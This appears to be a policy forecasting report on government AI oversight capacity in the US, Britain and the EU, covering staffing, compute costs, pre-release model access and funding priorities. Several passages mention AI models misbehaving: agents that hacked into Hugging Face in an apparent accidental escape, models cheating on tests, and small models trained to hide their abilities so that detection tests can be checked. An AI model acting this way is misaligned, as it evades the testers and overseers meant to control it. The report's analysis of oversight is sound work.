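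AI work in defence is harder to count because the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report their uses of AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon started War Force, its own recruitment drive within Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Contracts give a rough sense of scale. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The ceiling on each agreement is 20 times the US centre's annual funding.

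Britain's best-known adoption team is the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, or i.AI, which builds tools for public services. It began with 30 people in November 2023, had just over 40 by September 2024 (Trendall, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, 2024), and now has about 60 (Wani, *How to build an AI team in government*, 2026). Other departments have their own teams, and the Cabinet Office has advertised a salary of up to £163,000 for a director to coordinate adoption across all of them (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026). The £100 million in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) is meant for start-ups, so it adds few civil servants.

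The EU's AI Office handles both AI adoption and oversight, so its total headcount includes staff for both. The Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directed about €1 billion towards adoption in industry and public services, and none of that money pays for enforcement.

### Crowding out

Adoption teams may take scarce people and senior attention away from oversight. The clearest evidence comes from the top of UK AISI. Ollie Ilott, its founding director, became the science department's interim director general for AI in August 2025, a post that covered both "AI opportunities" and the institute (*Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). A year later he took charge of the prime minister's new AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Also in August 2025, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime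 minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025).

The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), which announced the taskforce, has one sentence on UK AISI, about moving responsibility for the institute to the same central office. A minister responsible for both will hear often about hospital waiting lists and planning delays, and perhaps about model testing only when something goes wrong.

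For technical staff, the evidence of crowding out is much weaker. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing Financial Times figures, reports that i.AI spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024-25, mainly because it could not recruit fast enough, and had 46 of its promised 70 staff by June 2025. UK AISI reached about 90 technical staff that summer. If one team was taking the other's candidates, it was probably UK AISI, which paid far more. Government Recruitment Service's *AI Evaluation Engineer (i.AI)* (2025) offered a salary of £55,403 to £70,219, less than half UK AISI's maximum.

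i.AI has since raised its offers. Wani's example is an engineer on £105,000 to £115,000, so the competition may now be closer. But the employers that i.AI's *About us* page names for former staff include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the health service and the justice ministry, and not UK AISI. The companies seem to be a bigger drain on both teams than the teams are on each other.

A rough calculation shows that competition from i.AI has little effect on UK AISI's hiring. If i.AI loses a quarter of its 60 staff each year, it has to hire 15 people a year to stay the same size. If one in five of them would otherwise have joined UK AISI, the institute loses three recruits a year, or 7 per cent of the 42 it needed in the earlier example of growth with 10 per cent attrition. Uncertainty about the institute's own attrition matters far more than this loss.

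Crowding out is probably even smaller in the United States, because Tech Force mostly wants junior software and data engineers, while the US centre needs people who can design a test for a new model. The centre would stay small even without Tech Force because it is short of money.

### Spillover

The opposite hypothesis is that adoption programmes help oversight by training officials and by opening routes for pay and hiring that testing bodies can use later. The best example is a $10 million grant to the US AI Safety Institute from the Technology Modernization Fund, which exists to update federal computer systems. According to Brookings, the grant was part of $51 million that the fund gave to AI projects after a call for proposals in 2024. It was as large as the testing body's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026, but someone tracking only that body's budget line would have missed it.

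UK AISI got its own exemption from the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists, rather than borrowing one from an AI adoption team as expected. According to a UK AISI advert reposted on the job site Jobijoba, the role falls outside the framework because it needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety. Pay at i.AI, an adoption team, rose later, and i.AI also tops up basic salaries with an allowance, but the timing alone can't show that it copied the institute.

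Hiring routes look more promising. About a third of US adverts for AI jobs used faster hiring procedures, compared with 17 per cent of adverts for other technical jobs. OPM also gives agencies in Tech Force shared lists of approved candidates (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026). NIST could in principle pick a tester from such a list, but it would still have to pay the tester from its own budget. An Energy Department official also complained in June that getting Tech Force recruits into their jobs took too long.

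Staff moves in Britain support both hypotheses. In August 2026 UK AISI named Henry de Zoete, a longstanding government adviser on AI, as its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had helped to set up the institute, so his appointment was more like a return than a transfer from an adoption team. Ilott's promotion is also ambiguous. The institute lost its founding director but now has a former director close to the prime minister, and a sponsor in that position could help it more than a few dozen recruits would. The next departmental budget will be a better guide to whether Ilott is acting as a sponsor.

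Bad experiences in one part of government also affect recruitment in others. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's national AI office under Biden, said that after the dismissals many people would "think twice" about government work, TIME reported. The people who lost their jobs in 2025 were mostly building benefits software, but that is unlikely to reassure a machine learning engineer deciding whether to join the US centre.

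These cases suggest that adoption competes with oversight for ministers and senior managers more than for testers. They justify little or no change to a forecast of technical staff. Who runs the combined office matters more for a forecast of money or political support.

### Coding job advertisements

Job adverts are one of the few public sources that show what governments want AI specialists to do. A forecaster can sort them with three codes:

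- **Oversight:** the main duty is to test developers' models, study the risks they create, or enforce rules on developers.
- **Adoption:** the main duty is to build, buy or check AI that the government itself will use.
- **Both:** the advert lists substantial duties of each kind.

Job adverts should be coded by their duties rather than their wording, as three British adverts show. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert, from June 2026, is for a team that studies AI's effects on society, and the institute's purpose is to understand the risks of advanced AI. The job counts as oversight whether or not the work concerns catastrophic risk.

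i.AI's *Lead Cloud Platform Engineer* is for someone to help teams deliver "frontier AI products" in public services. A keyword search for "frontier AI" would file it under oversight, but the job is adoption.

The 2025 evaluation engineer post at i.AI is hard to classify, because a tester at UK AISI could have the same title. The i.AI team's purpose was to use AI in the public interest, so the post counts as adoption unless its duties also included testing developers' models for danger. A second reader might well choose "both", and the forecaster should record the disagreement. Ilott's post as director general is a clearer example of "both", because its job description covers adoption and the institute.

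One advert can also cover several posts, as when the Justice AI Unit advertised four adoption posts in a single notice in June 2026. Forecasters should count vacancies rather than adverts where the advert gives a number, and count a post classed as "both" as half a post in each category.

#### The oversight share in the United States

Nobody has coded all the US adverts this way, but a rough estimate for the civilian federal government is possible.

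1. For oversight, take 28 people at the US centre.
2. For adoption, take the 500 in Tech Force, plus the 25 or so who remained from the talent surge, plus 160. The last figure is the number of full-time federal jobs requiring AI expertise that Brookings found advertised between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. This assumes that each advert led to one hire.
3. The oversight share is 28 / (28 + 500 + 25 + 160), or about 4 per cent.

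The estimate has a large margin of error. If the centre has 40 staff, only half of the Tech Force engineers work on AI, and no other staff are included, the share is 40 / 290, or 14 per cent. If the centre has 17 staff, all Tech Force engineers are included, and half of the roughly 1,600 AI jobs advertised since 2016 are still filled, the share is 17 / 1,317, or just over 1 per cent. The 160 adverts probably include a few of the centre's own, which would make the central estimate slightly too low.

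Contractors have the opposite effect. They were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details, which means much of the adoption workforce is not on the government's payroll. Some adverts for adoption jobs don't mention AI, so a search for the term will miss them. The estimate also leaves out defence and intelligence agencies.

Britain's oversight share depends heavily on which teams are counted. UK AISI has about 250 staff and i.AI about 60, so counting only those two would put the share at 81 per cent. The real share must be lower, because departmental teams like the one at the justice ministry do much of the country's adoption work, but it is probably still well above the American share.

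Coding a sample of adverts would improve the US estimate, but less than one might hope. If 4 adverts out of a random 100 concern oversight, the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 2 to 10 per cent. Mistakes in coding matter even more when one category is rare. Suppose the true share is 4 per cent, and a reader recognises 90 per cent of the oversight adverts but also mislabels 3 per cent of the others because they contain words like "evaluation". The reader will report

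0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.03 ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 per cent, which is about 60 per cent too high. Checking every advert coded as oversight a second time would remove most of this error, and with so few of them it would take an afternoon.

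## Compute and access to models for government testing

Government testers need computing power and access to models, but a bigger budget reliably buys only the computing power. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute lost access for 17 days, even though no government testing body has more money.

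### What testers use compute for

Testing an agent takes far more compute than asking a chatbot exam questions. In the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the model reads the result of every command before choosing the next one. Testers have to repeat the whole attempt because a single failure proves little. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Estimating its success rate to within 6 percentage points takes about 100 attempts. Testers need about 300 runs without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that a given misbehaviour happens in fewer than 1 run in 100.

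Researchers can also study an open-weight model from the inside by recording the numbers it computes as it runs and looking for patterns, such as one that appears when the model recognises a test. They need their own chips for this, because a developer's ordinary paid service returns only the model's output. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, the weights alone would fill 12.5 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the testers would need two standard eight-chip servers. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, running one copy of the model on those 16 chips would cost about $350,000 a year, or 3.5 per cent of the US centre's budget.

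Researchers have to train a model to answer some questions. For example, to learn whether a test would detect a model that hides its abilities, they can train a small model to hide its abilities and then run the test on it. Each experiment uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model, but a convincing result may require dozens of versions of the small model.

### Why longer tasks cost so much more

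AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The token counts and prices in this example are invented. Suppose that each turn, consisting of one command from the agent and the computer's reply, adds 5,000 tokens to the record, and that the model rereads the whole record at every turn. Over *N* turns it processes

5,000 × *N* × (*N* + 1) / 2

tokens. At $3 per million tokens, the costs are as follows.

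| | 100 turns | 400 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one run | 25 million | 401 million |
| One run | $76 | $1,203 |
| Ten runs | $758 | $12,030 |
| 70 tasks, ten runs each | $53,000 | $842,000 |

A task four times as long costs 16 times as much. If each of the 70 tasks in UK AISI's set of cyber tests took 400 turns, testing five models would use 42 per cent of the US centre's yearly budget.

Discounts for rereading old text lower the bill, but cost still grows faster than the length of the run. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, a 100-turn run costs about $9 and a 400-turn run about $126, so a run four times as long costs about 14 times as much. Engineers can also make the agent summarise its record from time to time, so that costs rise roughly in line with length. But a summary may leave out a password that the agent needs 200 turns later, and the test will then understate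 the model's skill. A test that stops when the money runs out can also understate that skill, since an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

### Where the compute comes from

| Source | Main attraction for testers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputers | Large, and often free to the testing body | Many other users |
| US National AI Research Resource | Shared computers and data | Meant for researchers and students |
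| National laboratories | Secure buildings and cleared staff | Weapons and science work come first |
| Commercial cloud | Available quickly, in any quantity | Full price |
| Company credits | Free, sometimes with early access to models | The supplier may be the company under test |

UK AISI has priority access to Britain's public computing, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips. Scientists and the people running the government's AI adoption programmes also want to use these machines. If UK AISI used 500 of Isambard-AI's chips all year, the time would be worth about $11 million at the assumed price. That is more than the US centre's entire budget, but UK AISI's accounts need not include the $11 million.

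American testers have no obvious equivalent. The National AI Research Resource has been a pilot programme since 2024, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to establish it in law, Roll Call reported. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, wants to prevent advanced AI research from being limited to large companies. The National Science Foundation also has a new operations centre to expand researchers' access to computing power (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). Academics could use either to develop tests that the US testing centre later adopts, but a forecaster should not count these computers as the testing centre's own.

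A developer would also be reluctant to put an unreleased model's weights on a machine that hundreds of outsiders use. The US centre's May agreements provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). That favours the national laboratories. Commercial cloud suits a testing body that needs many chips in the week before a release and few afterwards, but the largest cloud companies either build frontier models or own stakes in companies that do.

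In October the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety of AI agents. The computing, worth $50 million a year, is for academic laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). British cloud companies will supply it, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The yearly amount is five times the US centre's annual budget, but the pledge does not give anyone the right to see an unreleased model.

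### The biosecurity lab's credits

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab would depend on two AI companies for up to two-thirds of its resources. The government has promised £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The Next Web's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that the companies' share is not cash, and that the announcement gave no start date, site, director or period for the public money.

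Credits are worth less to a government testing lab than the same sum in cash, because the lab can't use them to pay a biologist or buy a rival supplier's service, and the supplier sets the prices. If OpenAI doubled its price per token, the same credits would pay for half as many runs. Donated credits may also cost the company much less than their face value. If serving a model costs half the list price, £100 million of credits costs OpenAI £50 million.

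If the funding were spread evenly over five years, the lab would receive £20 million a year from the government and up to £40 million a year from the companies. If both companies withdrew, the government would have to contribute up to three times as much to keep the work at the same scale. This dependence might lead the lab to avoid publishing a finding that embarrasses a donor, even if no donor asks it to. Having two donors reduces that risk, and a contract could forbid a company from withdrawing credits because of a finding. The Cabinet Office also hopes for philanthropic money, and the companies promise access to models, which the lab might not be able to buy with cash alone.

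The danger to oversight is limited for now because the lab mainly uses frontier AI rather than testing it. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Forecasters should not add its £100 million to UK AISI's £120 million, although both come from the same package. The lab would become a test of oversight only if it began examining whether its donors' models help people make biological weapons.

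### Access by consent

Without a developer's consent, testers can use their compute only on open-weight models, products already for sale, and models they have trained themselves. They usually get no access to a closed model before its public release.

Access that depends on developers' consent has sometimes worked well. The New York Times reported that in April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Developers benefit too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

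Five months later the American government intervened. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. Anthropic had already released a new model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had bypassed the British testers for the first time. The gap for Anthropic's best model, counted from that date to the American reversal on 11 October, was at least 32 days, nearly twice the usual 17.

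Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied for the reversal and said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). There has been one interruption in about three years. With the small-sample correction used earlier, the chance of another in any year is (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40 per cent. Access could still be available on most days, but the US government is most likely to hold back the models that governments most want to test.

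#### The American framework

The US centre has agreements with five developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Voluntary agreements can therefore change when a new administration takes office, as well as when a company loses interest.

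Trump's June order created a separate process for testing models' hacking skills. National-security agencies maintain a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to each covered model before the developer's first trusted partners receive it. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had disclosed neither the measures nor a starting date. The framework document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

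The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for funding. If the Pentagon agreed, American testing capacity could grow without new posts at the US centre.

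None of this brings a testing law closer. The June order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to compel companies to share models. The forecasting question about mandatory pre-release testing would resolve Yes only if one of the two governments abandoned its present approach within two years.

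### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The EU can compel a developer to cooperate. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, where necessary, obtain access to it, according to 高. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Formal proceedings may open in December or be delayed until January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

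An evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act requires testers and compute, whereas requests for documents mostly require lawyers and expert readers. The first use of Article 92 would therefore be better evidence of the AI Office's technical capacity than more document requests, although the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

Lawyers dispute whether these powers cover a model before its release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate unreleased models. Other lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. Read literally, the exemption covers a laboratory test of hacking skills, even one that ends with the model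 inside another company's network.

Article 55 is the best argument against reading the EU AI Act as exempting everything before release. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This duty would lose much of its meaning if the Act didn't apply before release. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, so whether the exemption covers it may depend on which versions the company was already selling in Europe in July.

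A further, weaker argument is that the exemption does not apply because Hugging Face's systems were real and the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

The Commission seems to have a stronger legal basis for asking a company with products on the EU market how it contains its tests than for asking to examine a particular unreleased model. If judges read its powers narrowly, access before release will be as voluntary in the EU as in Britain and the United States, and the AI Office will have leverage only once a model is released. A dispute over the first fine could easily last beyond 2028, so a forecaster should assume that this uncertainty will continue throughout the forecast period.

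### Getting more tests from a small team

If AI agents can write, run and mark tests, a team of 40 might do the work of a much larger one. UK AISI's red team already automates part of its work. For example, four people used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, also saves other organisations from having to build their own. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

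These examples show that software helps, but not that agents can take over an evaluator's judgement. No government testing body appears to have published a comparison of the same evaluation with and without agents. The nearest evidence comes from defence. The Next Web reported in October that two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. Someone still has to check whether each one is real, and at an hour each, 1,000 checks would take one person more than half a working year.

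The work that remains for people limits the gain. Suppose agents do 60 per cent of a tester's work ten times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Output rises by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 10) ≈ 2.2

so 40 people produce what 87 did before. Even infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 2.5. The remaining 40 per cent might include deciding what to test, negotiating with developers and working out whether a model solved a task or found a way around it. Automation also moves costs from salaries to compute. The best agents come from the companies under test as well, so a body that relies on them needs to recheck samples by hand and should avoid having a company's model mark that company's products.

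Outside firms can also build tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which makes evaluation tools, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US centre. The questions concern procedures that could have legitimate or harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

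The government and Scale divided the work sensibly. The government chose chemistry, Scale supplied the capacity to write the questions, and a company executive said that policy decisions must stay with the government. About 18,000 answers (600 × 30) would be a heavy burden for a centre with a few dozen staff. But the partnership took 20 months from its start in February 2025 to produce its first benchmark. A score on written questions also doesn't show how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. Measuring that requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

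Outsourcing also creates conflicts of interest. Scale works for private clients, and in 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company. The test questions are useful only while developers cannot train on them, so the government has to trust Scale to keep them secret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British version in which UK AISI helps set requirements for testing firms and the national accreditation service certifies the firms. That would spread the work, but it would need a wider mandate and take up the time of the institute's technical staff.

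### Two measures to track

**Compute per evaluator** is a body's yearly compute divided by its technical staff. The president's fiscal 2027 request gives a rough upper limit for the US centre. By the earlier estimate, the request leaves about $5.9 million for compute and everything else, or $174,000 for each of the 34 new posts. Based on the earlier example, $174,000 would buy each new tester about 140 runs of a 400-turn task at full price, or nearly 1,400 with the discount on rereading.

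A body that doubles its staff without buying more compute halves its compute spending per employee, even though its headcount has grown. Dollar figures are also hard to compare across years because prices change and tasks get longer. Forecasters should therefore convert spending into the number of full-length runs it can buy, using the same kind of task each year. They should also list cash, time on public machines and company credits separately, because a minister can withdraw the machine time and a supplier can withdraw the credits without changing the body's budget.

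**The share of major models tested before release** measures access. The forecaster lists the frontier developers at the start of the year, then counts their major releases and how many of those releases a given body tested before general availability. Kimi K3 does not count as tested because the British and American results come from work done after its release. For UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview counts as tested but Mythos 5.1 does not.

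Each testing body needs its own figure, because the September request cut off British testers so that American ones could go first. The numbers will be small. With 12 major releases in a year, a single refusal lowers the share by about 8 percentage points. Refusals are also hard to count. Jones described Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's first refusal, but two weeks later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote of a second within a month.

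Most of the evidence about which models governments have tested comes from developers' release documents and the testers' own reports. These sources will not cover every classified American test, so it will be unclear whether some models were tested. If a body is known to have tested 7 of 12 models and not to have tested 3, with no record for the other 2, its share lies between 58 and 75 per cent. A widening range would mean that governments or companies had begun to disclose less.

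## Judging whether capacity will aim at catastrophic risk or competitiveness

In January 2026 the US centre asked the public how to make AI agents more secure. NIST (2026) explained that the security risks could affect public safety, undermine consumer confidence and slow adoption. Public safety can be a matter of catastrophic risk. Consumer confidence and adoption belong to the competitiveness aim, which means using government AI capacity to help domestic firms, speed adoption or outpace rival countries. A body could fund the same engineer to run the same test for either aim, so a forecaster has to work out which aim the body would drop if it could not fund both.

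### Evidence that is hard to fake

A name is poor evidence because a minister can easily change it. Stated reasons are only slightly better. The press release announcing the British institute's new name was titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, but British ministers cite growth for nearly everything they fund, so its mention here is weak evidence. Six other kinds of evidence are stronger because they take more effort to produce.

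- Legal mandate: what the law tells the body to do. It is hard to change but often vague. Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, for example, includes promoting the uptake of AI, protecting health and safety, and supporting innovation.
- Budget lines: what the government pays for at the expense of something else.
- Published work: what staff have finished, apart from secret tests.
- Staff assignments: how many people work on each risk. A body can list loss of control among its priorities and have nobody working on it.
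- Reporting line: whose priorities the body's managers hear about every week.
- Freedom to publish: whether the body can release a finding that hurts a powerful domestic company.

Rost compared governance arrangements by asking the same questions of each, setting out the evidence behind every rating and marking the borderline ones. Another analyst who disagrees can then point to a particular claim instead of disputing the overall verdict. The coding below borrows that approach and asks two questions about each activity:

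1. If it succeeded, would it help to detect or prevent mass harm from AI?
2. Would it also help domestic firms, speed adoption or outpace a rival, beyond the benefit to everyone of avoiding a disaster?

An activity is labeled "catastrophic risk" if the answer is yes to only the first question, and "competitiveness" if it is yes to only the second. It is labeled "mixed" if both answers are yes and "neither" if both are no. The label depends on the activity itself, regardless of the reasons given in the press release.

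### Why cyber and biological security are mixed

A tool that finds weak points in a hospital's network makes a large AI-driven attack less damaging. It also serves competitiveness, because it gives the hospital's managers one less reason to put off buying AI and the seller may be a British company. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* makes the commercial case explicitly, arguing that businesses and agencies are delaying the use of agents because agents are hard to control, so better security would speed adoption.

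Work on biological security can also serve both aims. Faster vaccine development would help a country respond to an attack planned with AI or a natural outbreak, and it would also help vaccine exports. According to the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, Britain wants to be resilient to biological risks and a world leader in responsible innovation by 2030.

Testing whether a model can attack a network or help make a pathogen mainly produces knowledge of a danger. It therefore counts as catastrophic-risk work unless the testers also compare the model's price or general usefulness with those of rival models.

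### Britain's October package

HM Treasury announced four security programmes worth £415 million in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds six other items worth £206 million, for a total of £621 million. The government did not present this total itself, and the items may cover different periods, so the security and non-security shares are approximate.

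| Item | Amount | Code |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120m | Catastrophic risk |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Mixed |
| Tracking pathogens and developing countermeasures | £65m | Mixed |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m | Mixed |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Mixed |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60m | Competitiveness |
| Research and procurement | £60m | Competitiveness |
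| Local partnerships | £30m | Competitiveness |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23m | Neither |
| Chip-design academy | £18m | Competitiveness |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | Competitiveness |

Under this coding, 19 per cent of the money goes to catastrophic risk, 29 per cent to competitiveness and 4 per cent to neither, while 48 per cent is mixed. "Two-thirds for security" accurately describes the package, but less than a third of the security money goes to the body that tests models.

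The biosecurity lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, according to the Cabinet Office, and its first tasks do not include testing models. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks. It includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators and work on a possible regulatory sandbox, where companies could try such products under supervision. The security half of the package therefore also includes industrial policy. Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the AI minister argued Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

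UK AISI's £120 million is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. A minister told the UK Parliament that the institute's remit also includes crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. This work is valuable but does not concern mass harm, and nobody has published its share of the budget.

A second reader could get a very different result from the same list. Counting any defence against mass harm towards the catastrophic-risk aim would put its share at 67 per cent, while splitting the mixed items evenly would put it at 43 per cent. A sceptic could argue that UK AISI is mixed too, which would reduce the share to zero, because technical standards help British firms to sell AI and because the institute's work is supposed to increase public confidence and, as the government put it when it renamed the institute, "drive [AI's] uptake across the economy". Under the rule above,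 the argument about uptake doesn't count because it rests on a stated reason, but the point about standards is harder to dismiss.

The funding shares depend as much on the period covered as on how each item is coded. In June 2026 the government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, set out in *A decisive shift to power British AI*. If the plan counts as competitiveness and does not overlap with the October items, competitiveness accounts for 75 per cent of the combined £1.72 billion, and UK AISI's new money for 7 per cent. But £750 million of the plan is for a national supercomputer. If UK AISI gets priority on it, as it does on existing public computers, a reader could code that £750 million as mixed, and the competitiveness share would fall to 31 per cent.

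### What the US centre has published

The centre's name and brief changed in June 2025. Its lists and announcements provide 13 items from September 2025 to July 2026, which are only a sample of its work. NIST lists most of the standards work and agreements, and its *CAISI Research Blog* carries two of the technical articles.

| Code | Items |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: 2 | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; test of Kimi K3's hacking skills |
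| Mixed: 3 | Notice on the security of AI agents; article on competitions to attack AI systems; assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| Competitiveness: 4 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models (2025); evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026); standards initiative for AI agents; agreement to evaluate AI that federal agencies buy |
| Neither: 4 | Paper on the statistics of model tests; paper on monitoring AI after release; an international network's list of measurement practices; article on models that cheat in tests |

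All four evaluations in the sample assess Chinese models against American ones. The first, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and also examined censorship. On cost, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was 35 per cent less expensive on average. Buyers need that information, but it does not measure the risk of mass harm.

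Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

A more innocent explanation for the choice of models is that the centre can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish what it likes, whereas it tests closed American models by agreement. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for making the results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, so the sample omits most of its testing. If the unpublished evaluations mainly tested American models for hacking and biological-weapons risks, the centre's work focused on catastrophic risk much more than its publications did.

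#### A second reading of the same 13 items

A second reader could change four of the classifications. They could label the DeepSeek evaluations mixed because those also reported security flaws. They could count the GLM-5.2 assessment as catastrophic-risk work because it measured cyber abilities and safeguards against misuse. They could also count the article on cheating as catastrophic-risk work, since a model that finds a way around its test may be showing an early form of loss of control.

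The readers then agree on 9 of 13 items, or 69 per cent. From how often each reader uses each code, chance alone would produce agreement on 24 per cent, so Cohen's kappa is

(0.69 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.6

That is respectable, but the first reader finds 2 catastrophic-risk items and the second finds 4. The forecasting question about the centre's aim requires more than half, so the answer would be No either way. It would change only if the second reader's four mixed items also counted, making 8 of 13. They do not count under the question's wording, which requires catastrophic risk to be a document's main subject. Forecasters should settle whether mixed items count before 2028, as this could decide the answer.

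### The halt in publishing

In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. The centre was to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the centre was already doing the work that the order gave to a new group.

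The joint test of Kimi K3 came out in July despite the pause in publishing. The pause has also lasted longer than its stated reason suggests. The White House declared the testing framework final on 3 August, but ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Secrecy can help reduce catastrophic risk. The instruction came amid worry that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can attack would help an attacker. That would justify withholding methods and details, but not every result, because a short statement that the centre had tested a model and found its safeguards adequate or inadequate would reveal little.

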